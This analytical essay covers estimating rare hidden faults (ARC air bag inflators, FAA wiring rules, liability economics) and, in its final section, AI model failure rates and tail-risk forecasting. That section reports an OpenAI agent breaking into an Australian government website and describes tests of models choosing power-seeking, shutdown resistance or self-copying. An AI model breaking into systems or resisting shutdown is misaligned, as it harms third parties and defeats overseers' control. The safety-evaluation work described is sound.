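ARC compared the seven ruptures with the number of inflators made. On the early estimate of 67 million, one inflator in 9.6 million had ruptured. NHTSA objected that an inflator can rupture only when it deploys, and that the great majority never had. In September 2023 it estimated that about 2.6 million had deployed, which gives one rupture in about 370,000 deployments. In August 2024 it lowered its estimate to 1,349,802 deployments, which raised the rate to one in 192,829.

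A count as small as seven could easily have been much higher or lower by chance. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count of rare, independent events when the average is known. If the average were 2.8, seven or more ruptures would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time, and if it were 14.4, seven or fewer would be equally unlikely. The 95 per cent interval for the average therefore runs from 2.8 to 14.4, and dividing both limits by the denominator gives the range for the rate.

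| Denominator | Ruptures per million | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 67 million inflators (early estimate) | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.22 |
| 51 million inflators (2024 estimate) | 0.14 | 0.06 to 0.28 |
| 2.6 million deployments (2023 estimate) | 2.7 | 1.1 to 5.5 |
| 1.35 million deployments (2024 estimate) | 5.2 | 2.1 to 10.7 |

NHTSA was right to estimate how common the fault is from only the inflators that had fired, because, as with the standby pumps, only units that had to work count as trials. At NHTSA's revised rate, about 265 of the 51 million inflators would burst if all of them fired. ARC gets seven because it counts every unfired inflator as sound. GM pointed out that NHTSA had once used the whole population when investigating exhaust tips on the Mini Cooper, but an exhaust tip can do harm without a crash.

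ARC also argued that the number of inflators made can be counted directly, whereas NHTSA had to estimate the number of deployments. This is a fair criticism of the rate's precision. NHTSA's estimate fell by almost half within a year, and the new rate is close to the top of the earlier interval. That interval allowed for chance in the count of ruptures but not for error in the estimated number of deployments. The count of ruptures may also be incomplete. NHTSA learned of the 2009 rupture from a complaint dated December 2014, nearly six years after the crash, and did not order manufacturers to report every suspected rupture until 2015.

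To estimate deployments, NHTSA's statisticians start with the number of vehicles that have the inflator on the driver's side, the passenger's side or both. They apply a separate deployment rate to each side, based on past crashes, and adjust for scrapped vehicles and for older cars being driven less. They project these figures forward to estimate future deployments, then multiply by the rupture rate to get the expected number of future ruptures. NHTSA put its detailed projection in a separate report, and in its decision it says only that further ruptures will be rare but are to be expected.

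If another million of these inflators fire before the last of the cars is scrapped, roughly five will burst, or between two and eleven using the limits of the interval. One of the seven American ruptures was fatal, so five more would cause about 0.7 deaths on average, along with several serious injuries.

### What 918 clean tests could show

Early in the investigation, manufacturers collected 918 of the inflators from salvage yards and fired them. None burst, and some companies later cited this as evidence that there was no defect.

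On average, 918 deployments would produce 0.002 ruptures at NHTSA's first estimate of the rate and 0.005 at the revised rate. Even at the top of the revised interval, the chance of seeing any ruptures would be about 1 per cent. By the rule of three, the manufacturers would have had to fire about 578,000 inflators to have a 95 per cent chance of at least one rupture at the revised rate. Most of the inflators they tested also dated from 2001 to 2004, while five of the seven ruptures happened in later models.

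The tests could still have revealed a much more common fault. Takata, a Japanese company whose inflators led to the largest air bag recall, had test-fired 245,000 returned inflators by May 2016, and 660 of them, or one in 371, had burst. At that rate, 918 tests would have had a 92 per cent chance of producing a rupture, so ARC's inflators as a group were very probably safer than Takata's. But Blomquist warned in an expert report on the Takata inflators that small test programmes can be inconclusive even for a fault that common, since fewer than 1 per cent of inflators burst in many variants.

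Technicians X-rayed the 918 inflators before firing them and found debris intruding on the gas hole in seven, all of which worked normally. If the same share of the whole fleet, about 0.8 per cent, has such debris, and debris causes every rupture, only about one in 1,500 inflators with debris would burst. An X-ray can find debris that contributes to the danger, but nearly every inflator rejected for debris would therefore have been harmless, and the X-ray might miss a weak weld.

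A check with so many false alarms may still be worthwhile in a factory, where it is easy to look inside an inflator and cheap to scrap one. ARC installed automated cameras on its production lines between August 2017 and June 2018, and by March 2023 it had rejected 195,166 inflators because of them. NHTSA knows of no rupture in an inflator that passed this inspection, so it limited the proposed recall to those made before the cameras were in full use. The absence of known ruptures since then is weak evidence that the cameras work, because if 200,000 of the newer inflators had fired, only one rupture would be expected even without the cameras. The better reason to trust the cameras is that they check directly for the debris that blocked the hole in factory tests.

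### How many failures does the law require?

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act allows NHTSA to order a recall if the agency finds a defect and finds that it is related to safety. The second finding requires an unreasonable risk of an accident, or of death or injury in one. The Act sets no minimum number of failures for either finding, so NHTSA relied on decisions by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

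In a 1975 case about truck wheels made for General Motors, the court held that the government can prove a defect in a part that should last without replacement by showing a "significant" number of failures in normal use. The number must be more than trivial, and how many failures are enough depends on the part, its importance to safety and the circumstances of the failures. The government does not have to explain the failures in engineering terms, because its finding "may be based exclusively on the performance record".

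In 1977 the court considered carburettors that could cause engine fires. It held that an established defect is related to safety if it leads to events as dangerous as these fires and some are certain to happen in future. The court said that even a "negligible" number of expected injuries could be unreasonable, and that the Act's purpose was to prevent serious injuries before they occurred.

NHTSA drew on both rulings to argue that the graver the harm, and the harder it is to detect in advance, the fewer failures the agency needs to show. According to the Federal Register notice, a burst inflator is a clear example because it drives metal towards the driver's face and neck without warning, possibly in a minor crash that would otherwise have hurt nobody.

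This argument is more persuasive about the second finding, that the risk is unreasonable, than about the first, that a defect exists. The 1977 ruling applies where someone has already established a defect. Severity alone can't establish one, since any inflator might conceivably burst. NHTSA needed to show that ARC's inflators were more likely to burst than inflators have to be.

It did so partly by comparing them with other makes. Manufacturers had reported 18 confirmed ruptures of front air bag inflators made by companies other than ARC and Takata. NHTSA excluded ten that happened abroad and six that involved substandard or imitation products. It excluded another because a tool seemed to have damaged the canister and the carmaker doubted that it had burst. That left one rupture, against ARC's seven. The exclusions are reasonable, but NHTSA compared only counts. It had insisted on deployments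 as the denominator for ARC's inflators but gave no such denominator for the others. It added that the one remaining case was of limited use for comparing rates, because the carmaker had recalled whole models after that rupture and nobody could know how many more there would have been.

Some companies argued that the 1975 ruling also required NHTSA to weigh safety benefits against cost. NHTSA answered that the court was discussing parts that wear out, such as tyres and brakes, and that an inflator should not burst at any age.

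### Do all 51 million inflators share the fault?

NHTSA concluded that every inflator in the recall population was defective, even though it accepted that the overwhelming majority would work. It argued that all of them had been friction-welded in the same way, without an adequate inspection afterwards. The population covered inflators from five ARC plants, in Tennessee, Mexico, China and Macedonia, and about 11 million that another company, Delphi, had made under licence until 2004.

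The manufacturers objected that these inflators differed in design and production and that nobody had proved a common cause. Kia called the rupture in its car an isolated case of unknown cause. GM suggested that excess or low-density propellant might have contributed. Fiat Chrysler (FCA) wanted to exclude the 2009 and 2017 ruptures because their causes seemed to differ from the rest. Excluding them would lower the rate to one in 270,000, still well within the interval. Hyundai contrasted the case with Takata's, in which investigators had agreed on a cause before the recall.

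NHTSA had a good answer on the legal point, because the 1975 ruling did not require it to find a cause. BMW, GM and Volkswagen had also each recalled cars with ARC inflators after a single rupture without identifying the cause. But those recalls mostly covered only the production batch that the burst inflator came from, in some cases fewer than 1,000 vehicles. A record of failures can show that the failed units had a fault, but a regulator needs some idea of the cause to decide how many other units share it. Jacqueline Glassman made this point in a public comment, accepting that NHTSA might not need a root cause but saying that it did need some meaningful relationship between the failures to infer a problem across the whole class.

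A few companies wanted their models left out. Having had no ruptures was a weak reason to exclude a carmaker, because seven ruptures could involve at most seven of the 13 carmakers, so at least six would have had a clean record whatever the cause. At the average rate, a company whose cars had accounted for 100,000 deployments would have a 60 per cent chance of seeing no rupture.

All seven American ruptures involved inflators from the plants in Knoxville or Reynosa. Four more inflators, from Knoxville or Xi'an in China, burst abroad, and one of them killed a driver in Canada in 2016. None of the confirmed ruptures in vehicles involved an inflator made by Delphi. If Delphi's inflators were as likely to rupture as the others and their share of deployments matched their 22 per cent share of production, there would be about an 18 per cent chance that none of the seven American ruptures involved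 one. That is too high to show that Delphi's inflators were safer. But they are old, so a larger share of them has probably deployed. If they accounted for 40 per cent of deployments, the chance would be only 3 per cent. A breakdown of deployments by factory would therefore help to show whether they were safer.

The inflators in one group of cars may also be more dangerous than the rest. Three of the seven ruptures happened in Chevrolet Traverses from the 2015 and 2017 model years, and after the third, GM recalled the Traverse and two related models from model years 2014 to 2017. This could be chance, since anyone who searches a list of accidents for a pattern is likely to find one. But if the Traverse inflators were worse, the rate for all the others would be closer to three per million than five.

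NHTSA had evidence that the problem was more widespread. The cameras showed excessive debris on all 20 of ARC's production lines, across its five plants. ARC had also reported 34 ruptures in its batch tests, at least 23 of which resembled the ruptures in cars. In 2016 ARC reproduced four ruptures in 50 test deployments and identified five manufacturing variables that seemed to make a rupture more likely when they were outside their limits. In a 2020 patent application, it called designs that needed two simultaneous welds "problematic" and said they made weld particles more likely to escape. Patent applicants have a reason to emphasise the faults of older designs, but ARC described the same mechanism that NHTSA suspected.

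This evidence shows that debris was widespread, but the risk may not have been. The seven salvaged inflators with debris all worked, which suggests that a rupture also needs something else, and NHTSA acknowledged that several variables might have to combine. If one of those variables occurred at only some plants or in some years, a smaller recall would have removed most of the danger. But nobody could say which plants or years, because ARC's attempts in 2017 to reproduce the ruptures more precisely had failed.

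The cause was still unclear, so the outcome depended on who had to resolve the uncertainty. NHTSA quoted another 1977 ruling to argue that manufacturers should carry the burden of compiling data on failures in their own cars. The manufacturers wanted NHTSA to identify the dangerous group first. No manufacturer had produced convincing evidence that any group of inflators was safe, and after each small recall another inflator outside it had burst. The FAA's test for an airworthiness directive would have raised the same difficulty because it also requires a finding about other units.

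In December 2024 NHTSA stepped back from seeking the recall after the industry questioned whether all of the inflators were defective, according to ABC News' *US retreats from seeking recall of nearly 50 million air bag inflators*. Fortune (2024) quotes NHTSA as saying that the issues could affect "the appropriate scope of any recall" and that it needed to investigate further. Transport Topics' *NHTSA Retreats From Massive ARC Air Bag Recall* reports that the agency planned to request more information from ARC, the carmakers and the companies that assemble air bag modules, and might invite more comments before any final decision. The retreat suggests that NHTSA had difficulty both with the low rupture rate and with showing convincingly which inflators were at risk.

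### Twelve ruptures and an unknown number of units

NHTSA moved much faster in 2026 against inflators marked DTN60DB. These were easy to define as a group because anyone could read the marking. In its initial decision, NHTSA (2026) said unknown importers had brought them into the country, probably illegally. It issued the order on 29 April, 27 days after that decision.

NHTSA's *Final Decision That Certain Frontal Driver Air Bag Inflators Contain a Safety Defect* lists 12 ruptures between May 2023 and February 2026, which killed ten drivers and severely injured two. All were in Chevrolet Malibus or Hyundai Sonatas. In at least ten of the cars, the inflator was a replacement installed after an earlier crash had deployed the original air bag. NHTSA could not estimate how many of these inflators were in American cars, so it could not calculate a rupture rate per unit.

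It reasoned instead from the fact that every DTN60DB inflator known to have deployed in a crash had burst. This sample is badly biased, because investigators examine an inflator when it has killed someone, and few people would look for a marking on one that had worked. Without that bias, 12 ruptures in 12 deployments would mean, with 95 per cent confidence, that at least 78 per cent of such inflators burst when they fire.

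The bias hardly matters for the decision. If 99 inflators had fired normally and unnoticed for each one that burst, the rate would be 1 per cent, still about 1,900 times the revised rate for ARC's inflators. The two rates would be equal only if about 2.3 million DTN60DB inflators had already fired. That is more than NHTSA estimates have fired in ARC's entire population over 24 years, and it is implausible for an illegal replacement part.

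There was also little opposition. No carmaker had to defend the inflators or pay to replace tens of millions of them. Jilin Province Detiannuo Safety Technology, the Chinese company that DTN appears to refer to, said that faulty installation or other parts might have caused the accidents and that the inflators might be counterfeits. NHTSA rejected the first claim because autopsies and police reports showed that pieces of the inflators had caused the injuries. It considered the second irrelevant because under the Act it can find a defect in a product without proving who made it.

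Recognising that the ruptures were connected was the slowest step. NHTSA received the first complaint in June 2023 and knew of five ruptures by July 2024, all in Malibus with substandard air bag modules. Photographs from three crashes in 2025 then showed the same marking, and investigators confirmed it on fragments from three earlier crashes. NHTSA opened its formal investigation in October 2025, after eight ruptures and six deaths, and four more drivers died before the order.

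The order immediately bans the sale and import of the inflators, and it requires whoever made or imported them to notify owners and provide a remedy. Nobody has identified the importers, so many owners may never receive a notice. The inflators already in cars are easier to find than a faulty one among ARC's, because a label on the side with the electrical connector remains visible after the inflator is installed in the air bag module. A mechanic who removes the module from a car with a replacement air bag can recognise a dangerous inflator without testing it.

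## Why make a check mandatory, and when is it worth its cost?

A car buyer can compare fuel consumption before paying and judge the seats after a week, but will find out whether the air bag inflator contains weld debris only if it bursts. Economists call such products credence goods. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term for valuable qualities that a buyer cannot evaluate in normal use. Its example is the removal of an appendix, which helps the patient only if the appendix was diseased.

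### Why sellers and owners check too little

Suppose a factory can test each standby pump for $50, and the test prevents $80 of expected flood damage. Buyers would pay the extra $50 if they could tell which pumps had been tested. If they can't, a competitor can skip the test, make the same claims and charge $50 less. The careful manufacturer then loses sales and may give up testing. Reputation does little to prevent this, because years can pass before a pump has to work.

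Owners can also have a reason not to look for faults. In Defense Daily's *Cost of new wire inspections may limit them to voluntary compliance*, an unnamed source suggests that airlines might hesitate to fit older aircraft with more sensitive circuit breakers. The source says a dormant wiring fault is acceptable while nobody knows about it, but once someone has found and recorded it, the airline has to repair it, which could turn a day out of service into a week.

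### What liability leaves out

Courts could correct this by making manufacturers pay for the harm they cause. The economist Steven Shavell examined how well that works in a formal model. In Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, a company spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises

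x + p(x) × h

But the company minimises

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where q is the probability that victims sue and y is the company's assets. The last term is the smaller of h and y, because a company cannot pay more than it has.

Suppose a check costs $2 million and lowers the probability of a $100 million accident by ten percentage points. It averts $10 million of expected harm, so it is well worth doing. But if victims trace only one such accident in ten to the manufacturer, the manufacturer bears only a tenth of the expected loss. The check then saves the manufacturer $1 million, so the manufacturer will not spend $2 million on it.

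The textbook remedy is to divide the damages by the probability of having to pay them. *Deterrence and Damages* gives the example of a violation with a 25 per cent chance of being punished, where the ideal penalty is four times the harm. Polinsky and Shavell argue in *Punitive Damages* that, to deter harm, courts should ordinarily award extra damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. In the manufacturer's case, a court would multiply the damages by ten, to $1 billion. The manufacturer would then expect the check to save it the full $10 million, so it would do the check.

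This remedy is least reliable for hidden faults. A court needs to know what share of accidents victims trace, but the untraced ones are missing from the records. American courts also face a constitutional ceiling on punitive damages of about ten times the compensation, which *Penalizing Punitive Damages* (Calandrillo, 2010) criticises as economically arbitrary. If victims trace one accident in ten, the court would have to add nine times the compensation, which is just under the ceiling, but if they trace one in fifty, it would have to add forty-nine times. Finally, multiplying the damages changes nothing for a manufacturer with assets of $100 million, because it cannot pay $1 billion and so still expects to save only $1 million.

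In Shavell's model, the regulator doesn't know how dangerous each company is and has to set one standard for all, so under regulation alone the safest companies spend too much on care and the most dangerous too little. Regulation is still better than liability when few victims sue, when companies have few assets, or when companies differ little in the harm they could do. Liability alone is best if every victim sues and every company can pay. In other cases, the two work best together, and the regulator's standard can be lower than under regulation alone because the threat of damages leads the more dangerous companies to exceed it.

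A hidden fault shared across a fleet often meets the conditions for regulation. The case is stronger when the regulator knows of a danger that companies underestimate, a situation Shavell also considers. NHTSA, for example, could compare inflator ruptures across carmakers when each company had seen only one or two.

### When something less than a mandatory check would do

By the same economic argument, a mandate is sometimes unnecessary. If a warehouse owner's pump fails and floods only the owner's stock, the owner bears the whole loss and needs only good information. If investigators can reliably trace an accident to the manufacturer and the manufacturer can pay for it, liability gives the manufacturer enough reason to check. Liability also leads to court costs only after an accident, while a mandatory check costs money every time. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell,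 1983) lists administrative cost among the four factors that should decide between liability and regulation.

Insurance can help when owners know too little. A company that insures 10,000 basements will notice the floods that a single owner has never experienced, and it can offer a lower premium to anyone who tests the pump. Compulsory liability insurance can help when manufacturers have too few assets to pay for the harm they cause. Insurance doesn't solve the problem of untraced harm, because an insurer has no reason to charge for claims that nobody will make.

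Disclosure works if the buyer is the person at risk and can understand the result. A label that says "tested under load for 24 hours" might let careful pump makers charge more. A similar label on a dam's valves would do little for people downstream, who didn't choose them. If manufacturers can choose the test, they can pick one their products will pass.

The government could also tax risky products. *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell, 2011) recommends such a tax only for harm that would not lead to a suit. But to set the tax, the government has to estimate the expected harm, which is the hardest figure to obtain for a fault that nobody has seen.

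### The break-even rule

Even when companies would do too few checks, a particular check may cost more than it is worth. It pays if

p × c × H > K + (1 − p) × f × A

where p is the probability that the fault exists, c is the coverage, and H is the harm averted by finding the fault, after deducting the cost of fixing it. K is the cost of the check, f is the probability of a false alarm when there is no fault, and A is the cost of acting on one. H has to allow for the possibility that no demand ever meets the fault. If a fault would do $100 billion of harm but has only a one-in-ten chance of ever mattering, H is $10 billion.

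The following table gives the break-even value of p for an illustrative check that costs $20 million and prevents $10 billion of harm if it finds the fault. A false alarm costs $1 billion, for example because the manufacturer withdraws a sound product.

| Coverage | False-alarm rate | The check pays if the probability of a fault exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.4% |
| 2% | 0 | 10% |
| 50% | 5% | 1.4% |
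| 2% | 5% | 28% |

Cutting the cost of the first check from $20 million to $10 million would halve the break-even probability, and so would raising its coverage from 50 to 100 per cent. False alarms can matter more than the check's price or coverage, because at a 5 per cent rate they cost $50 million on average, two and a half times the price of the check.

There is also a probability of a fault above which the regulator should withdraw the product immediately rather than wait for a check. Immediate withdrawal averts $10 billion if the fault exists and wastes $1 billion if it doesn't, so it is better than doing nothing when the probability of a fault is above about 9 per cent. The check in the bottom row is therefore never worth doing. It is also more likely to raise an alarm for a sound product than for a faulty one. The check in the third row is the best choice between 1.4 per cent and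 about 16 per cent, above which immediate withdrawal is better.

A break-even figure lets a regulator decide without estimating p exactly. One who believes that p is between 3 and 10 per cent can still order the third check. The rule should count only what the mandate adds, though. If most manufacturers already do the check, most of its benefits exist without the law.

### Can unseen faults justify any rule?

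If the possible harm is large enough, almost any suspicion passes this test. If H is $1 trillion, the break-even probability for the first check in the table falls to one in 25,000. By the rule of three, an engineer would have to examine 75,000 independent designs without finding a fault to support a claim that the probability is lower. Someone who wants a rule can always explain a clean record by saying that the fault is there but has not shown itself, while citing any failure as evidence for it.

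The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a related criticism of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). In its strong form, the principle requires regulators to act against a possible serious harm even when the evidence is incomplete. Sunstein argues that this gives no guidance, because regulating and not regulating both create possible serious harms. A regulator who applied the principle consistently could do neither. It appears to give guidance only because people focus on one danger and overlook the others.

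Mandatory safety checks can create danger by pushing people into riskier activities. If an inspection order grounded so many aircraft that 300,000 people each drove 1,000 miles instead of flying, about three people would die on the roads at the American road death rate for 2013. That is the number of deaths at which the FAA would normally act on a fault in an airliner.

The break-even rule can accommodate this part of the criticism, because a regulator can add the deaths on the road to the cost of the check. But the rule can't prevent anyone from inventing a value for p. The general argument for a mandatory check already requires severe harm and a check with useful coverage. To guard against invented probabilities, a regulator should also have to show how the fault could arise, cite a precedent or a test result, and give a measured figure for the check's coverage. The regulator should have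 to drop the mandate if the checks keep finding nothing.

Some of these conditions are easier to meet than others. An imaginative engineer can describe a mechanism for almost any failure, and severe harm is easy to describe too. Requiring a precedent or test result does more to exclude idle speculation, because it demands physical evidence, such as the crash in the Lauda Air case or the blocked inflators found in factory tests in the ARC case. Coverage measured with planted faults is even harder to fake. A regulator who insists on these conditions might occasionally miss a real danger, when a new kind of fault has no precedent and no test yet exists. It then makes more sense to pay for research into a test than to require everyone to perform one that may not work.

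### What if the checks find nothing?

The last condition is meant to let evidence count against the rule, but whether it does depends on coverage. Suppose a regulator puts the probability of a fault in a design at 1 per cent and orders the 50 per cent check, with no false alarms. One clean result lowers the probability to about 0.5 per cent. A second lowers it to about 0.25 per cent, if its chance of missing the fault is independent of the first. That is below the break-even figure of 0.4 per cent, so a third check would not be worth $20 million.

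If a check has coverage of only 2 per cent, a clean result barely lowers the estimated probability of a fault. A regulator who began with an estimate of 20 per cent would need about 40 clean results to reach the break-even figure of 10 per cent, even if each check had an independent chance of finding the fault. If the check always missed the same faults, no number of clean results would rule those out. The objection that nothing could count against the rule is therefore correct for a weak check, and for any check whose coverage nobody has measured.

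A strong check can also find nothing because it deters unsafe behaviour. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to model private inspectors who examine AI companies on a government's behalf. Companies see how much the inspectors have invested in detection before deciding whether to take safety precautions. If the government pays inspectors only for catching unsafe companies, good inspectors deter the companies, catch nobody and earn nothing. They then have no reason to invest in detection, and the companies can go back to skipping precautions. The paper recommends paying inspectors unless they miss unsafe behaviour that they should have found.

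This result comes from a model, not from observation, but it shows why dropping every check that finds nothing is a mistake. The mistake matters most for faults that manufacturers can avoid by taking care, such as weld debris. It matters less for faults such as cracks in old wires, which form whether or not anyone plans to inspect them. To find out whether the check is what keeps manufacturers careful, a regulator could exempt a few of them at random and later take some of their products apart. If those products were also sound, the check was probably unnecessary.

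### How the FAA justified its wiring inspections

Aircraft wiring was a test case for many of these arguments. In 1996 a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, and all 230 people aboard died. Investigators thought a wiring failure had most likely let a spark into the tank. In 1998 a fire brought down Swissair Flight 111, killing 229 people. Canadian investigators found signs of electrical arcing on a cable where the fire had probably started, but could not establish the exact cause.

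It was clear how worn wiring could start a fire. Vibration and repairs wear away insulation, and sparks from the bare wire can ignite the dust and lint that collect on wire bundles. Inspectors then found 3,372 wiring defects in 81 older aircraft, about 42 per aircraft, according to the FAA's 2005 rule proposal, *Enhanced Airworthiness Program for Airplane Systems/Fuel Tank Safety*. The DC-9s had about eight each and the DC-8s about 70. Another group tested wiring from six retired aircraft in a laboratory to find out how well visual inspection had detected its deterioration, which is the right way to measure what share of faults a check detects.

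Data were missing on how often wiring failed in service and what those failures cost. Airlines had to report equipment failures to the FAA, but the database had no code for wiring, so an engineer could not simply look up how many flights had turned back because of a bad wire. In 2003, Charles Huber, an FAA official, told an advisory committee that a rule whose costs exceeded its benefits would be "dead on arrival" at the White House budget office, Defense Daily reported. Officials also said that an accident could justify only one rule. The FAA had already used Flight 800 to justify its rule on fuel tanks and Flight 111 to justify replacing flammable insulation.

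The committee therefore considered making the inspections voluntary and requiring only better training for mechanics. Tony Heather of Britain's Civil Aviation Authority objected that training alone had about a 15 per cent chance of long-term success, compared with 50 per cent for changes such as added maintenance tasks and 85 per cent for a new design. Some members replied that his figures came from outdated research.

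The FAA's *Enhanced Airworthiness Program for Airplane Systems/Fuel Tank Safety* (2007) required airlines to add wiring inspections to their maintenance programmes. To replace the missing data, FAA staff reread thousands of failure reports and picked out the ones that involved wiring. The justification changed considerably between the proposal and the final rule. The figures below cover 25 years and are present values at the time of each analysis.

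| | 2005 proposal | 2007 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents and incidents averted | $262 million | $151 million |
| Delays, unscheduled landings and similar disruption averted | $78 million | $238 million |
| Total benefit | $341 million | $388 million |
| Cost | $209 million | $233 million |

The safety benefits alone exceeded the cost in the proposal but not in the final rule, partly because airlines were moving to smaller aircraft and partly because the FAA now expected the rule to prevent 60 per cent of wiring failures instead of 68 per cent. The total benefits still exceeded the cost because, after the rereading, the FAA raised its forecast of unscheduled landings caused by wiring from 1,118 to 2,202 and added more than 13,000 other disruptions.

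Boeing questioned whether delays belonged in the justification for a safety rule. The parcel airline UPS pointed out that the FAA had valued a delay of three and a half hours at $35,739 in this proposal, while its figures in another proposal implied only $5,130. The FAA replied that wiring failures were more disruptive than the delays in the other proposal, and that federal guidance required it to count every real benefit. The second point is sound, because leaving out delays would understate the value of an inspection that prevents both fires and delays. But the rule's benefits would not have covered its costs without counting avoided delays, so the FAA had not shown that the inspections were worth their cost as protection against crashes.

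The estimate of 60 per cent was also critical, and it came partly from the judgement of engineers who had read the reports. The Regional Airline Association thought the true figure was at most 23 per cent. The benefits are proportional to this figure, and the rule breaks even at 36 per cent. At 23 per cent, the benefits would be about $149 million, far below the cost.

On the other hand, the FAA's analysis of past accidents left out Flight 800, Flight 111 and accidents that wiring had caused indirectly. The FAA valued each life at $3 million, so preventing another accident like Flight 800, which killed 230 people, would have been worth $690 million before discounting. That is more than the rule's undiscounted cost of $416 million. After the FAA published its proposal, investigators traced seven fires on one model of regional jet to short circuits in the same electrical component, although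 regional airlines had argued that their aircraft needed less attention because their wiring was simpler.

The FAA rejected a stricter version that would have required cleaning and inspection at least every three years. That version would have cost about $250 million more without a matching benefit. The FAA also warned that moving and bending wires too often damages them, so more frequent inspection could have created some of the faults it was meant to find.

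The FAA could build its case because bad wires cause many small failures as well as a few disasters, and airlines had reported the small ones, though nobody had sorted the reports. Aviation Today's *New Wire Rules to Enhance Safety* (2006) mentions efforts to add more detailed categories for wiring hazards to maintenance logbooks, which would make the next count easier. If a fault causes no trouble before the disaster, there are no such reports, and the regulator has to estimate p from tests.

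## What are the fleet and the exposure when the product is an AI model?

A developer might test a new AI model on 100,000 prompts, the requests that users type into it. If the public then sends the model a billion prompts a day, it receives another 100,000 about every nine seconds. To judge what the test shows about a hidden fault, an analyst has to know how many of the test prompts could have triggered it, which requires deciding what counts as a unit and what counts as a demand.

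### Units and demands

The model version corresponds to the aircraft design. Training produces numbers called weights, which determine how the model responds. Every running copy of a version uses the same weights, so a fault in them is present in every copy from the first day, like the valve spring that was too weak. A unit is a running copy, or a product built on the model, such as a customer-service assistant. A demand is any situation that can trigger the fault.

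The number of running copies is a poor measure of the fleet, because the provider starts and stops copies as traffic changes. It is more useful to count products, since they differ in ways that affect safety. For example, one company may let the model make payments, while another only lets it answer questions. Developers also build safeguards around a model, and these can differ between products. In June 2026 an agent from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into an Australian government website. (An agent is a model that can take actions by itself, such as browsing websites or running programs.) Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes it as an internal agent without the safeguards that public models usually have. A test of one product can therefore be weak evidence about another, even if both use the same weights.

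### Which failure rate?

Suppose a model causes ten serious failures in a day. Its failure rate could be any of the following, depending on how much it is used. The volumes of use are made up but plausible.

| What the analyst counts | Number in a day | Failure rate | Faults it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 1 in 10 million | Harm that builds up in one person over many conversations |
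| Queries | 1 billion | 1 in 100 million | Dangerous answers to a single question |
| Agent-hours | 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | Faults that become likelier the longer an agent works unattended |
| High-stakes actions | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Faults that matter only when the agent can do something drastic, such as deleting records |

As with the air bag inflators, the denominator of the failure rate should include only occasions when the fault could have shown itself. An agent that ignores access restrictions can't show that fault while summarising a document, so summaries shouldn't count as successful trials. If its developer reports failures per query, the agent will look far safer than it is.

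High-stakes actions are also the hardest to count, because someone has to define them and find them in the logs, and a company that builds its own product may not share its logs. The choice of what to count matters more as people give agents more responsibility. If the share of queries that lead to a high-stakes action rises tenfold, the harm from a fault in those actions will rise tenfold, even though the model is no worse.

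### A fault that occurs once in 10 million uses

Suppose that a fault shows itself once in 10 million uses, at random. The chance that 100,000 test prompts trigger it at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 1%

At a billion uses a day, the same fault causes about 100 failures a day. Testers would need 30 million prompts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. If all 100,000 prompts pass, the rule of three puts the failure rate at no more than three in 100,000, which could still mean up to 30,000 failures a day.

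*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example. If a fault causes a harmful answer once in a million queries, a model that receives a million queries a day will give one harmful answer a day on average. About 37 per cent of days would have none, so even a full day's trial could easily miss the fault.

Heavy use also reveals faults quickly if people recognise the failures. With 100 evident failures a day, the developer would probably hear of the problem within hours. If users report only one failure in 1,000, the first report arrives after ten days on average, after about 1,000 failures.

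All of this assumes that test prompts resemble real ones. Testers can find a fault more easily by choosing prompts that are more likely to trigger it, but the share of failures in the test is then no longer an estimate of the failure rate in real use.

### Forecasting failures from near misses

A test can provide more information than a count of passes and failures. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply the next time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that it leads to a given behaviour. The researchers, most of whom work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, use the test queries with the highest elicitation probabilities to forecast what will happen among many more queries.

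Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. The forecast assumes that for large n

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants. The researchers estimate both from the ten riskiest queries in the test, then calculate Q for a much larger n.

For example, suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. Asking 1,000 test queries once each would almost certainly produce no failure. But going from the riskiest of 100 queries to the riskiest of 1,000 shrinks the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If each further tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks it by another third, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will produce a failure about once in 460 attempts, and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 60.

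Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72 per cent were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were badly wrong. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72 per cent of those from a simpler statistical method.

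The researchers also gave a Claude model different standing instructions, as companies do when they build products on it, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, resisting shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of five percentage points. A model's answers to such questions may differ from what it does as an agent.

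The largest deployments in these experiments were at most about a thousand times the size of the test, but going from 100,000 test prompts to a day with a billion uses is a factor of 10,000. The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers did. A more basic limit for hidden faults is that the forecast depends on near misses. If only one particular phrase triggers the fault and no test query resembles it, the test results contain no trend to extrapolate.

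Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, because this takes little computation. Measuring the probability of any harmful answer normally means asking the same question thousands of times. Angell and colleagues found a way that takes less computation for models whose weights they could alter. They made a copy that gave harmful answers more often, collected those answers, and corrected for the alteration. If the altered copy was 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain answer, that answer counted as one-thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

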